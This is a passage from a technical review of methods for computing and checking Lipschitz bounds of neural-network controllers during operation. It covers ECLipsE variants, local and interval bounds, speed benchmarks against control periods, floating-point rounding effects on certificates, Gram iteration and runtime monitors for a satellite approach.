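Mᵢ = λᵢI − ¼λᵢ²Fᵢ.

The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is λᵢ − ¼λᵢ²σ_max(Fᵢ). A large value is desirable, because the next step uses the inverse of Mᵢ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λᵢ = 2/σ_max(Fᵢ),

and the smallest eigenvalue is then 1/σ_max(Fᵢ), which is always positive. The program computes Fᵢ, λᵢ and Mᵢ for each hidden layer in turn and applies the formula for L² at the last one.

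For the two-unit network:

- F₁ = W₁W₁ᵀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so λ₁ = 2/4 = 0.5.
- M₁ has 0.5 − ¼ × 0.25 × 4 = 0.25 and 0.5 − ¼ × 0.25 × 1 = 0.4375 on its diagonal.
- L² = 1/0.25 + 1/0.4375 = 6.286, so L = 2.507.

This narrowly passes the test against 2.6. Most of the gap to 2.236 comes from using one multiplier for both units. A little comes from choosing that multiplier without using W₂, since the best shared multiplier, about 0.585, gives 2.474.

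ECLipsE-Fast never does worse than the product of the norms. No eigenvalue of Mᵢ is below 1/σ_max(Fᵢ), so σ_max(Fᵢ₊₁) is at most σ_max(Fᵢ) times the squared norm of Wᵢ₊₁. Repeating this argument through the layers gives the product as the worst case. (The published proof ends with Mᵢ equal to I/σ_max(Fᵢ), which holds only as an inequality. If it were an equality, the method would always return the product.)

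A bound computed with a shared multiplier can still be far above the true constant. In the earlier projection example, two layers each multiply a different entry by 4. With a ReLU between them, the true constant is 4, while the product of the layers' constants is 16. ECLipsE-Fast gives 11.5, and even the best shared multiplier gives 8.5. Separate multipliers give exactly 4, so only they would show that the weights already met the limit. They work because they have the same effect as rescaling the units. ECLipsE-Fast also returns 4 if a program rescales this network's units first.

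| Method | Order of cost | Cost for 3 layers of 64 units | Bound in the two-unit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | nm² per pass | 1.2 × 10⁴ per pass | 2.828 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | nm³ | 7.9 × 10⁵ | 2.507 |
| ECLipsE | nm⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 2.236 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | n⁴m⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 2.236 |

The racing drone's network has three layers of 64 units. The complexity figures omit constant factors, so they show how the amount of computation grows rather than how long it takes. A pass is one round of power iteration, which estimates a matrix's spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) says power iteration is lightweight but the resulting bound can be loose for the whole network. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says methods based on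 LipSDP generally still scale much worse than multiplying the layers' spectral norms.

ECLipsE-Fast also suits a check with a deadline because it can use rough norm estimates in the hidden layers. Power iteration approaches a norm from below, and in the norm product an underestimate can make the final bound too low. In the hidden layers of ECLipsE-Fast, any λᵢ below 4/σ_max(Fᵢ) keeps Mᵢ positive and the bound sound, so the estimate of σ_max(Fᵢ) only has to be more than half the true value. The last layer needs a true maximum, but if the controller issues a single command, WₗMₗ₋₁⁻¹Wₗᵀ is one number. An engineer could therefore fix the number of power-iteration passes in advance, which makes the run time much easier to predict.

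### Bounds for a ball of inputs

All the bounds so far are global, and they assume that any ReLU might switch on or off. Near a given measurement most units may do neither. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, use this to compute a bound that holds inside a ball with centre c and radius r. At each layer the program takes four steps:

1. It reads off the diagonal of Fᵢ. The square root of entry j is a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to unit j alone.
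2. It runs the network at c and finds the value vⱼ entering unit j. Anywhere in the ball, that value lies within r times the unit's Lipschitz bound of vⱼ.
3. It finds the smallest and largest slope, αⱼ and βⱼ, that the activation has in this range.
4. It chooses the layer's multipliers using the narrower slope limits and passes the resulting matrix Mᵢ to the next layer.

The ranges in the first layer depend only on that layer's weights and biases and on the ball, so they are valid from the start. Each later range relies on slope limits that the program has already established. If αᵢ and βᵢ stand for diagonal matrices of a layer's slope limits, the formula for Mᵢ becomes

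Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼Λᵢ(αᵢ + βᵢ)Wᵢ(Mᵢ₋₁ + WᵢᵀαᵢΛᵢβᵢWᵢ)⁻¹Wᵢᵀ(αᵢ + βᵢ)Λᵢ,

and with αᵢ = 0 and βᵢ = I it reduces to the earlier one.

Within a ball of radius 0.1 around (1, −1), the first unit of the two-unit network has an input between 1.8 and 2.2, so it is on and has slope 1. The second unit's input is between −1.1 and −0.9, so it is off and has slope 0. The local bound is therefore exactly 2, which is lower than the global constant.

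The same calculation explains why the lane-keeping network's local bound rose earlier from 0.5 to 10.5 when the radius of the ball around an offset of 0.8 metres doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. At the larger radius, the input to the third unit ranges from −0.35 to 0.05, so the unit may switch on.

For smooth activations, the paper's general rule for the third step correctly takes the steepest slope anywhere in the range. But its formula for tanh takes the slope at whichever end of the range is nearer zero. For the range from −1 to 0.5, this gives 0.79, while the steepest slope is 1, at zero. An implementation that used this formula for ranges containing zero could return a bound that is too low.

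The method has three variants, which differ in how they choose the multipliers. Acc solves a semidefinite program for one multiplier per unit. Fast also uses a solver, but for only one multiplier per layer. CF uses a closed form like that of ECLipsE-Fast, which requires replacing every positive lower slope limit with zero. The variants give different bounds on a ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0), where the first unit is always on and the second may switch. Acc gets arbitrarily close to the exact value, 2.236, while Fast gives about 2.34. CF gives 2.507, no better than the global method, because replacing the lower slope limit with zero discards the information that the first unit is always on.

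For runtime checks, Xu and Sivaranjani recommend starting with CF and moving to a slower variant only if the bound is too loose. Since the work grows in proportion to depth, a program can time the first layer and then choose the tightest variant that should finish in the time available. This estimates the usual time but doesn't limit the worst case, because a solver may need more steps for some layers than for others. If Fast's answer for a layer violates the matrix constraint, the program uses CF for that layer. If Acc's answer violates it, the program uses the tighter of Fast and CF, or CF if Fast fails too.

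As the ball shrinks, the bound from Acc or Fast approaches the gradient norm at the centre, which is the network's slope there in its steepest direction. In a ReLU network, no unit can switch inside a small enough ball, so every layer is linear and the program merges the layers into one matrix whose norm is exactly the gradient norm. Around (1, 1), for example, the merged matrix is W₂W₁ = (2 1), and its norm is 2.236. The exception is a centre that lies exactly where a ReLU switches, because even the smallest ball then contains both slopes. With tanh, the slopes never become exactly constant, but the gap between αⱼ and βⱼ closes as the radius goes to zero. No valid bound can be lower than the gradient norm, so the method can't be improved in the limit.

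Lower slope limits are particularly useful when a controller has to stabilise an unstable plant. In the earlier example of such a plant, the remainder g(x) = 3.6x + f(x) needed a Lipschitz constant below 2.6. Suppose the network is f(x) = −2tanh(x). As before, bounding the two parts separately gives 5.6. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) applies the slope inequalities to a linear term and a network layer together, which keeps their signs and lowers the bound here to 3.6. This is still too large, because tanh is almost flat far from the target and the network corrects very little there. For states between −0.5 and 0.5, however, the slope of tanh is at least 0.786, so the slope of g is at most 3.6 − 2 × 0.786, or about 2.03, which is below the 2.6 limit. Replacing the lower slope limit with zero, as CF does, would raise the bound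 back to 3.6.

### After a weight update

When a weight matrix W changes by D, the response that takes the least computation is the rough update described earlier, ‖W + D‖ ≤ ‖W‖ + ‖D‖. In the two-unit network, raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 raises the norm product from 2.828, which already failed the test, to at most 2.970.

Some updates allow the program to start from a tighter bound. If only the last layer changes, the new network is the old one plus D applied to the hidden values. Lipschitz bounds add when functions are added, so the new bound is the old bound plus ‖D‖ times the bound for the hidden layers. With an exact constant of 2.236 for the old network and a hidden-layer bound of 2, an update with ‖D‖ = 0.1 gives 2.236 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.436, which passes. This suits controllers that adapt only their last layer. A network that adapts only its biases doesn't need a new global bound,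 because none of these global methods uses the biases. A local bound does depend on them, because they affect which units are on.

If the hidden layers change, the program can reuse the old multipliers, because the exact split is valid for any positive multipliers that keep every Mᵢ positive. A slow solver can therefore find good multipliers before deployment. After each update, the program inserts the new weights and repeats only the matrix calculations, which takes as much computation as ECLipsE-Fast. With the first weight at 2.1 and the old multipliers of 0.5 and 2, the bound is 2.336, while the new exact constant is 2.326. Running ECLipsE-Fast on the new weights gives 2.626, which fails the test. If an update is so large that some Mᵢ stops being positive, the old multipliers no longer give a valid bound, and the program must use ECLipsE-Fast or wait for the solver.

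### Propagating intervals

Some checks need only the range of commands the network can output, and interval propagation bounds it directly. If a layer's inputs lie in intervals with centres c and half-widths h, its outputs before ReLU lie in intervals with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|h, where W is the weight matrix, b is the bias and |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

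For the ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 1), both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The first unit's output lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the second's between 0.9 and 1.1, so the command, which is their sum, lies within 3 ± 0.3. The exact Lipschitz constant gives 3 ± 0.224. The first interval is wider because it covers a square around the ball, and the command reaches 3.3 at one corner of that square.

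More seriously, interval propagation ignores the dependence between units that share inputs. On the same inputs, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) equals x₂, which has the range 1 ± 0.1. Interval propagation treats the two terms as unrelated and gives 1 ± 0.3. Further layers can make this overestimate worse.

Interval propagation does better than a Lipschitz bound when a command saturates. For the earlier network that outputs 5x, cut off at −1 and 1, interval propagation finds those limits exactly, while a Lipschitz bound misses them. A program can compute both ranges and keep only their overlap, since the true command must lie in each. The same method can narrow the unit ranges inside ECLipsE-Gen-Local.

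## Benchmarks of speed and tests of numerical soundness

The only way to determine whether a program can compute a Lipschitz bound in the time between two control commands is to time it, and the result applies only to the machine used. The effects of rounding need separate tests, because the proofs behind these bounds assume exact arithmetic, which no vehicle's computer provides.

### Times for random networks

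Xu and Sivaranjani timed ECLipsE, ECLipsE-Fast and two versions of LipSDP on a Windows laptop with a 12-core processor. They generated 40 ReLU networks with four inputs and one output, one for each combination of eight depths from 2 to 100 layers and five widths from 20 to 100 neurons. They drew the weights from a normal distribution, then scaled each layer so that its spectral norm was a random number between 0.4 and 1.8. They stopped any calculation that ran longer than 15 minutes.

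The table gives the time for six of these networks, followed by the bound as a percentage of the norm product. A lower percentage means a tighter bound.

| Layers × neurons | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE | LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | LipSDP, one multiplier per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.001 s, 92% | 0.374 s, 84% | 5.594 s, 92% | 5.684 s, 84% |
| 5 × 60 | 0.005 s, 92% | 3.551 s, 84% | 8.790 s, 92% | 9.410 s, 84% |
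| 5 × 100 | 0.016 s, 92% | 7.818 s, 84% | 10.356 s, 92% | 15.009 s, 84% |
| 20 × 100 | 0.070 s, 90% | 35.685 s, 80% | 210.090 s, 90% | 789.330 s, 80% |
| 50 × 20 | 0.006 s, 62% | 16.731 s, 38% | 23.968 s, 62% | 83.294 s, 38% |
| 100 × 100 | 0.190 s, 78% | 188.536 s, 61% | over 15 min | over 15 min |

The depths probably include the output layer, so a network with 2 layers has one hidden layer. ECLipsE and the per-unit LipSDP should give the same bound when there is only one hidden layer, and their bounds agree to three decimal places on all five 2-layer networks, which supports this reading.

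ECLipsE-Fast's bound is almost as tight as that of the LipSDP version that also uses one multiplier per layer. For 5 layers of 60 neurons, the bounds are 2.611 and 2.606, and ECLipsE-Fast is about 1,800 times as fast. ECLipsE's bound is similarly close to that of LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron, at 2.391 against 2.390, but on a network this small ECLipsE is less than three times as fast.

The very large speed ratios for small networks are somewhat misleading. According to the n⁴m⁴ formula, going from 2 layers of 20 neurons to 5 layers of 100 should multiply LipSDP's work by more than 20,000, but the per-unit version's time less than tripled. Most of the first five seconds is therefore probably fixed overhead, such as setting up the solver, and a leaner implementation might be much faster on a network small enough to steer a drone. The advantage is real for deep networks, where LipSDP's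 own calculation takes most of the time.

Xu and Sivaranjani also ran CPLip and LipDiff. CPLip took 6 milliseconds on 5 layers of 60 neurons, about as long as ECLipsE-Fast, but over ten minutes on 20 layers of 40 neurons. They describe CPLip as the most accurate method for small networks, but almost every bound they list for it is, to within rounding, half the corresponding LipSDP bound. This suggests a scaling mistake, so these bounds are not a sound basis for ranking the methods. LipDiff ran on two data-centre graphics cards and still returned bounds far above the norm product, in one case by a factor of more than two million.

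### Comparison with control periods

At 100 Hz the control period is 10 milliseconds, and ECLipsE-Fast took less than that on 15 of the 40 networks. The network closest to the racing drone's, which has 3 layers of 64 neurons, has 5 layers of 60. ECLipsE-Fast took 5 milliseconds on it, which would use the whole computation budget in the earlier 100 Hz example.

A controller running at 1 kHz has a period of 1 millisecond. Only two networks in the benchmark, both with 20 neurons per layer, have recorded times that short, and those times would leave none of the period for sensing or inference. No recorded time is close to the 0.1-millisecond period of a tokamak controller.

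ECLipsE would have to run in the background because its 3.551-second computation spans 355 control periods at 100 Hz. If it could use only 5 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond period, a network that learns in operation could adopt new weights about once every seven seconds.

Each figure in the benchmark is a single time, without a spread or a worst case, and some figures suggest that the times vary widely. With 100 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast took 70 milliseconds for 20 layers but only 58 for 30 layers, although the deeper network requires about one and a half times the work. The 20-layer run thus took nearly twice as long per layer. An engineer who set a deadline of 5 milliseconds because the benchmark lists that time should therefore expect some checks to finish late.

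A flight controller is also much slower than a laptop. On the PX4 autopilot, one inference of the network with 96 hidden neurons takes 93.4 microseconds. If those neurons form two layers of 48, ECLipsE-Fast needs several products of 48 by 48 matrices per layer, and each product takes 48 times as much arithmetic as multiplying one such matrix by a vector. Running it on the autopilot would therefore take roughly 4.5 milliseconds at least, or about three control periods at 650 Hz. But the algorithm needs only a few million operations for a network of this size, so well-compiled code on the laptop could probably beat the published times.

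The use of random weights is another reason for caution, because training may align the directions in which successive layers stretch most, which would make the norm product a tighter bound than it is for random matrices. Xu and Sivaranjani tested four trained networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with 784 inputs and 3 layers of between 100 and 400 neurons. All the methods gave very similar bounds, so the slower ones gained little. A controller with a dozen inputs might behave like the random networks or like the trained ones, and the only way to find out is to run the methods on it.

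### What a tighter bound is worth

On the shallow random networks, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound about 8 per cent below the norm product. This changes the result of a stability test only if the norm product exceeds the limit by less than about 8 per cent. For the network with 5 layers of 60 neurons, the norm product is 2.830, which fails the limit of 2.6 from the contraction example. ECLipsE-Fast gives 2.611, which narrowly fails too. ECLipsE takes three and a half seconds to give 2.391, which passes.

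These percentages measure how much each bound improves on the norm product, not how close it is to the true Lipschitz constant. If the true constant were 1.5, all the bounds for this network would be loose.

A bound that is a few per cent tighter can save a lot of work in an offline proof. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) verify controllers for plants with random disturbances. They aim to prove that, with at least a chosen probability ρ, the plant reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. Their certificate is a function V that decreases on average in every step. V is at most 1 at the starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe ones, so the plant can become unsafe only if V rises a long way despite its tendency to decrease.

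Like Wei and colleagues, they check the decrease at a finite number of points and subtract a margin that covers the surrounding cell. Here the margin is the size of the cell times

K = L_V L_f (L_π + 1),

where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz bounds for the certificate, the plant and the controller. If K doubles, the cells must be half as wide, and a plant with four state variables needs 16 times as many of them.

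Suppose L_π is much larger than 1 and the program can lower both network bounds by 8 per cent, as ECLipsE-Fast does for the shallow random networks. K then falls by about 15 per cent, which roughly halves the number of cells in four dimensions. Lowering both bounds by 16 per cent, as ECLipsE does, leaves about a quarter of the cells. A few seconds spent on a tighter bound are clearly worthwhile before a verification that takes hours. (The percentages are only illustrative here, because Badings and colleagues measure distance by adding up the absolute differences, while ECLipsE uses ordinary length. They tighten their own bounds by giving the neurons different weights in that sum, which works like rescaling the units.)

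Sometimes the true Lipschitz constant is itself large, so no algorithm can compute a small valid bound. If ρ is 99.9999 per cent, V has to rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million at the unsafe ones. If the two sets are one unit apart, L_V is at least 999,999. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. This makes the condition on the average decrease somewhat harder to satisfy, but in their experiments the benefit of the smaller constant outweighed this.

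Local bounds offer larger gains. Xu and Sivaranjani tested ECLipsE-Gen-Local on random ReLU networks with five inputs, two outputs, 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer. They bounded the slope inside a ball of radius 1 and compared 13 algorithms. Their local bounds were significantly tighter than the global ones, partly because they used a competing method's global bound wherever it had no local version, and a global bound has to cover every input. In a separate, more informative experiment, they shrank the ball and the bound approached the exact slope at the centre, as the theory predicts.

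CF, the closed-form variant, is reportedly nearly instantaneous. It does much the same matrix work as ECLipsE-Fast, plus one run of the network, so it probably takes about as long. For a network with 5 layers of 60 neurons, a laptop could probably meet the 25-millisecond deadline for the vehicle discussed earlier, moving at 2 metres per second, but probably not the racing drone's 1.8-millisecond deadline. The Acc and Fast variants call a solver for each layer, so their times should be closer to those of ECLipsE.

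### When the solver's answer is wrong

A solver works in floating-point arithmetic and may return an answer that slightly violates its constraints. Local bounds make this more likely. If a ReLU unit is certain to stay on throughout the ball, its lower and upper slope limits are both 1. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the unit's multiplier can then grow indefinitely without changing the solver's objective. The solver may return a multiplier of 10¹⁰ for this unit and 1 for its neighbour. Double precision stores about 16 significant digits, so adding such numbers leaves only about six digits for the smaller one, and the loss can grow over several layers.

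Their program avoids this by solving only for the multipliers of the units that might switch. It sets the remaining units' multipliers to a moderately large multiple of the average and caps all of them. It then tests the matrix constraint, as described earlier.

Any positive multipliers that satisfy the constraint give a valid bound, so only this final test has to be correct. But the test also uses floating-point arithmetic, and rounding can make a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is −10⁻¹⁷ appear to have no negative eigenvalues. Requiring every eigenvalue to exceed a small positive margin solves this, if the margin is proven to be larger than the rounding error.

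### Certificates that rounding refutes

Rounding affects the controller as well as the check. If a program rounds its steering command to the nearest hundredth of a radian, inputs that give 0.0049 and 0.0051 before rounding produce commands of 0 and 0.01. Two inputs on opposite sides of the rounding threshold can be arbitrarily close together, and their commands will still differ by 0.01. So no finite L satisfies the Lipschitz inequality for this program, even if the formula it computes has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

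Ordinary floating-point arithmetic has the same kind of steps, but they are much smaller. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, rounds each result with a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Lipschitz bounds are usually too high by a few per cent or more, and that excess might absorb the rounding error, though this is not guaranteed.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier on networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. The networks are image classifiers, which score every class and choose the one with the highest score. Suppose the winning score leads another by a margin m, and L bounds how fast that margin can change. If m > Lε, no image within distance ε can reverse the order. With L = 2 and ε = 0.3, a lead of more than 0.6 is enough. The certifier, by Tobler and colleagues, computes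 in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, but the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly.

The first search looked for any pair of inputs that contradicted a certificate. It found such pairs for all three networks tested, and Murray stopped it after 30 pairs per network. The certified distances were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision, which has 11 significant bits instead of 24, they were larger, about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, as one would expect if rounding was the cause.

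The second search used the usual certification distances for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, and accepted only images with ordinary pixel values, including real test images. It found no counterexamples for the three ordinary networks. Rounding can invalidate such a certificate only if the errors in the two images' scores together exceed the certificate's spare margin plus the excess in the Lipschitz bound, and in a normally trained network those errors are far too small.

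Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors in the output about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33 per cent accurate, compared with 98.40 before. The exact certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of these certificates. After similar changes to networks for clothing and for small colour photographs, the search refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those issued. The search may miss some pairs, so the true numbers could be higher.

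The result is directly relevant to controllers that choose from a short list of instructions, such as the ACAS Xu networks, because they are classifiers. It also matters for a vehicle that accepts new weights from outside. The altered networks had the same Lipschitz constants as the originals and almost the same accuracy, so neither a Lipschitz check nor an ordinary accuracy test would have detected the change.

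### A separate bound for rounding

Murray keeps the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and adds a second number D, which limits how far the rounded output can be from the exact one. D has to hold for every input in the region, not just at one point. His theorems concern classifiers, but the same deviation bound works for a controller. Let f be the exact network and f̂ the program that runs on the vehicle. Going from f̂(x) to f(x), then to f(y), and finally to f̂(y) gives

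‖f̂(x) − f̂(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ + 2D.

The program computes D one layer at a time. Let rᵢ be an upper limit on the length of the vector that leaves layer i, and let |Wᵢ| be the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For ReLU networks,

rᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖rᵢ₋₁ + ‖bᵢ‖,

Dᵢ = (‖Wᵢ‖ + κ‖|Wᵢ|‖)Dᵢ₋₁ + κ‖|Wᵢ|‖rᵢ₋₁ + u‖bᵢ‖,

plus a negligible term for numbers close to zero. Here u is the relative rounding error of a single operation, and κ is about (n + 1)u for a layer with n inputs, as long as nu is small. The recursion starts with D₀ = 0 and with r₀ equal to the length of the longest input in the region.

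The first term of Dᵢ is the old error, magnified by the layer. The second term is the new error from multiplying and adding. It uses |Wᵢ| because positive and negative products may cancel in the exact sum, but their rounding errors might not cancel. The calculation is valid only if no number exceeds the largest value the format can store, so the program also tests two inequalities per layer that rule out overflow.

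Suppose a network about the size of the racing drone's has four weight matrices, each with at most 64 inputs, and no biases. Suppose also that every ‖Wᵢ‖ is at most 1, every ‖|Wᵢ|‖ is at most 4, and input vectors have norm at most 1. In single precision, κ is at most 65 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Each layer adds about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to D, for a total of 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. A sensor error of 0.05 can move the exact command by up to 0.05, and rounding adds at most about 0.00012.

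In half precision, κ is 0.032 and D is 0.62. The exact network's commands never exceed 1 in size, so a possible error of 0.62 makes the bound useless. Similarly, Murray's method certified no inputs in half precision. This is a drawback for small flight computers, where low precision saves memory and time.

D also grows with the magnitude of the input. Suppose the same network receives a drone's position in metres from its launch point, and the drone is 200 metres away. D is 200 times larger, and 2D is 0.025. The Lipschitz term for a position error of 1 centimetre is only 0.01, so most of the bound comes from rounding. Measuring the position from a nearby waypoint, before the network receives it, would reduce D again.

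Murray's experiments show the same effect. Two of his networks have the same architecture, but the norm of the inputs is 207 times the certified distance for the network trained on colour photographs and 35 times for the one trained on handwritten characters. Allowing for rounding reduced the share of certified photographs from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent, but the share of certified characters only from 86.17 to 85.01 per cent. Also running the network in double precision and measuring how far the two results differ raised the share of certified photographs to 32.95 per cent.

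Rounding also weakens what a contraction proof can promise. The term L‖x − y‖ vanishes as two states approach each other, but 2D remains. In the earlier loop with ‖A‖ = 0.74 and ‖B‖ = 0.1, a network with L = 1 brings the state to within

0.1D / (1 − 0.74 − 0.1) = 0.625D

of its resting point and keeps it there. For the single-precision network that distance is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is far below the noise of any sensor on a drone. The proof no longer shows exact convergence, but nobody flying the drone would notice.

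### Bounding a norm from above

The norm product and the formula for D both use the spectral norm of every weight matrix. Power iteration estimates that norm by measuring how much the matrix stretches a trial vector. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so both results could be too small.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from the other side. It starts with A₀ = W and repeatedly computes

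Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀAₖ₋₁.

Each step squares the spectral norm, so the norm of W is the 2ᵏ-th root of the norm of Aₖ. The program doesn't know that norm either, but it can easily compute the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller. Hence

‖W‖ ≤ ‖Aₖ‖_F^(1/2ᵏ).

The gap closes quickly, because the largest singular value dominates the sum more with every squaring. The first matrix of the earlier two-unit network has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, so its spectral norm is exactly 2. Starting power iteration from the vector (1, 1), the two methods give:

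| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Errors of this size compound in a deep network. If power iteration stopped after one round and underestimated each of four such norms by 2.2 per cent, their product would be almost 9 per cent too low. An unlucky starting vector is worse, since power iteration started from (0, 1) would return 1 however long it ran, if it made no rounding errors.

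Using the Frobenius norm of W instead of the iteration would be safe but far too loose. In Murray's networks, simple formulas of this kind overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, which inflates the product over all layers by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

Gram iteration also involves rounding, and its repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large to store. Murray therefore divides each Aₖ by a bound on its Frobenius norm. The program computes the large matrix products in double precision, adds a proven bound on their rounding error to the result, and rounds every square root up. For the colour-photograph network this took 19.5 seconds, while the same iteration in exact fractions took tens of hours. The norms agreed to about ten significant digits.

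### The time and limits of the sound check

On an Apple laptop, the check that allows for rounding took between 0.5 and 7.7 milliseconds per input on average. The fastest result came from a network with 28 inputs and five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Even 0.5 milliseconds is half the control period at 1 kHz. If the controller's weights are frozen and r₀ covers the whole operating region, an engineer can avoid this delay by computing L and D once before deployment and storing both.

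ERAN, the alternative verification tool in Murray's comparison, can also allow for rounding but is slower. It took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a data-centre graphics card. In single precision, it lost most of its certificates on three of the five networks, even though Murray had configured it to count only part of the rounding error.

When the weights change, the norms must be recomputed, which takes much longer than the check. Murray reports 2.8 seconds for the network with hidden layers of 128 neurons and 192 seconds for the one with layers of 1,024. At 100 Hz, 2.8 seconds is 280 control periods. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 milliseconds for 5 layers of 100 neurons, but it ran on a different computer and did not account for rounding.

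Much of this difference may be avoidable. The time to compute the norms grew about fourfold whenever the width doubled. The work of tracking errors also grows fourfold, whereas the arithmetic in a matrix product grows eightfold, so the bottleneck is probably the error tracking, which the program still does in exact fractions. Tracking errors in ordinary floating-point numbers, always rounding upwards, might make the program fast enough to recertify a small controller several times a second.

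The method's theory requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes tanh and sigmoid. Murray expects that adding a term to the bound would cover them, but he has not proved this. A designer who wants to keep a controller's commands within limits could instead use hard tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. The theory covers hard tanh, but the certifier handles only ReLU networks with a linear output layer.

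The proofs are machine-checked, but the Python program that applies them is not. The proofs assume that the processor rounds each result to the nearest representable number and keeps very small results instead of replacing them with zero. Some software replaces them, including the standard single-precision path of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Murray gives adjusted constants for that case, so an engineer has to find out how the vehicle's processor and software round before choosing the constants.

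## Simulated control loops with checks during operation

A simulated control loop can show how often a moving vehicle would pass a check and what it would do after a failure, as far as the model of the plant is accurate. A benchmark can show that the check is fast, but neither of these. Henzinger and colleagues check a barrier function while a satellite approaches its target, and Kostelac and colleagues check the commands sent to a flexible wing. In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, Wei and Liu (2021) repeatedly verify a network as its inputs or weights change, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) trains a small network while it helps control an oscillator.

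| Study | Plant or task | Learned part | Average time per check | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues | Satellite rendezvous | Barrier function with 16 to 256 neurons | 2.5 to 10.4 ms | Warning, then a fallback |
| Wei and Liu | Predicting human motion | Network with 100 neurons per hidden layer | 0.12 to 3.9 s when reusing earlier results | Stop and repair the network |
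| Kostelac and colleagues | Aircraft wing in turbulence | Table of commands | Not reported | Default command or retraining |
| Lippi | Oscillator that represents a robot joint | Network with 8 neurons | No check | No fallback, but a simple controller always runs alongside the network |

None of these programs recomputes a proven Lipschitz bound on a network while the loop runs. Wei and Liu's program comes closest because it uses such a bound at every step, but they compute the bound in advance.

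### Looking ahead of the satellite

The satellite has to approach a target in orbit without leaving a safe region along its line of sight. Its state is its relative position and velocity along three axes, six numbers in total. Every 0.1 seconds, a controller chooses a thrust along each axis. The monitor has no access to the controller and uses only a model of the orbit and the limits on the thrust.

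The network that Henzinger and colleagues verify is the barrier function B. All the states with the same activation pattern, meaning that the same ReLU neurons are on, form one of its linear regions, which they call a cube. A one-dimensional example is

B(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which is positive between −1 and 1. For positive x only the first neuron is on, and B has slope −1. For negative x only the second is on, and the slope is 1. At the edge x = 1, the rule that B must not decrease there simply means that x must not increase. In a larger network, each cube gives a set of linear inequalities like this one, which a computer can check quickly.

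In every control period the monitor does the following:

1. It computes all the states the satellite could reach one step later with any permitted thrust, then repeats this up to a chosen horizon. Together these states form a cone.
2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the check passes, and the barrier function plays no part in it.
3. Otherwise, the program searches between the current state and an unsafe one, halving the distance each time, for a cube on the boundary where B = 0.
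4. It verifies the barrier conditions in that cube and then in neighbouring boundary cubes that overlap the cone. A neighbour's activation pattern differs in exactly one neuron.
5. If any cube fails, the monitor issues a warning, which stays on for the rest of the run.

Henzinger and colleagues trained four barrier functions of different sizes and tried to verify each one over the whole state space with SEEV, an offline tool. They then ran the monitor on 323 simulated approaches from random starting states.

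| Layers × neurons | Offline result | Runs passed, looking 4 s ahead | Runs passed, looking 20 s ahead | Average check, looking 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Safe, after 50 s | 323 | 323 | 4.1 ms |
| 4 × 8 | Safe, after 253 s | 323 | 323 | 8.2 ms |
| 8 × 16 | None within 2 hours | 318 | 142 | 4.0 ms in runs that passed, 7.8 ms in runs that failed |
| 16 × 16 | Unsafe, after 6 s | 318 | 142 | 4.4 ms in runs that passed, 8.9 ms in runs that failed |

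The third row provides the strongest support for the method. The offline tool produced no result for that barrier function in two hours, while the monitor found violations in a few milliseconds per step. The monitor adds less for the largest network because the offline tool had already rejected that network in six seconds.

The two faulty barrier functions passed exactly the same number of runs at every horizon. A likely explanation is that in these runs the cone never reached an unsafe state. That depends on the orbit and the thrust limits but not on the barrier function. If so, the 16-layer function failed in every run that relied on it. (The counts for the 8-layer function fall 17 short of 323 at the longest horizon, so its record is less clear.)

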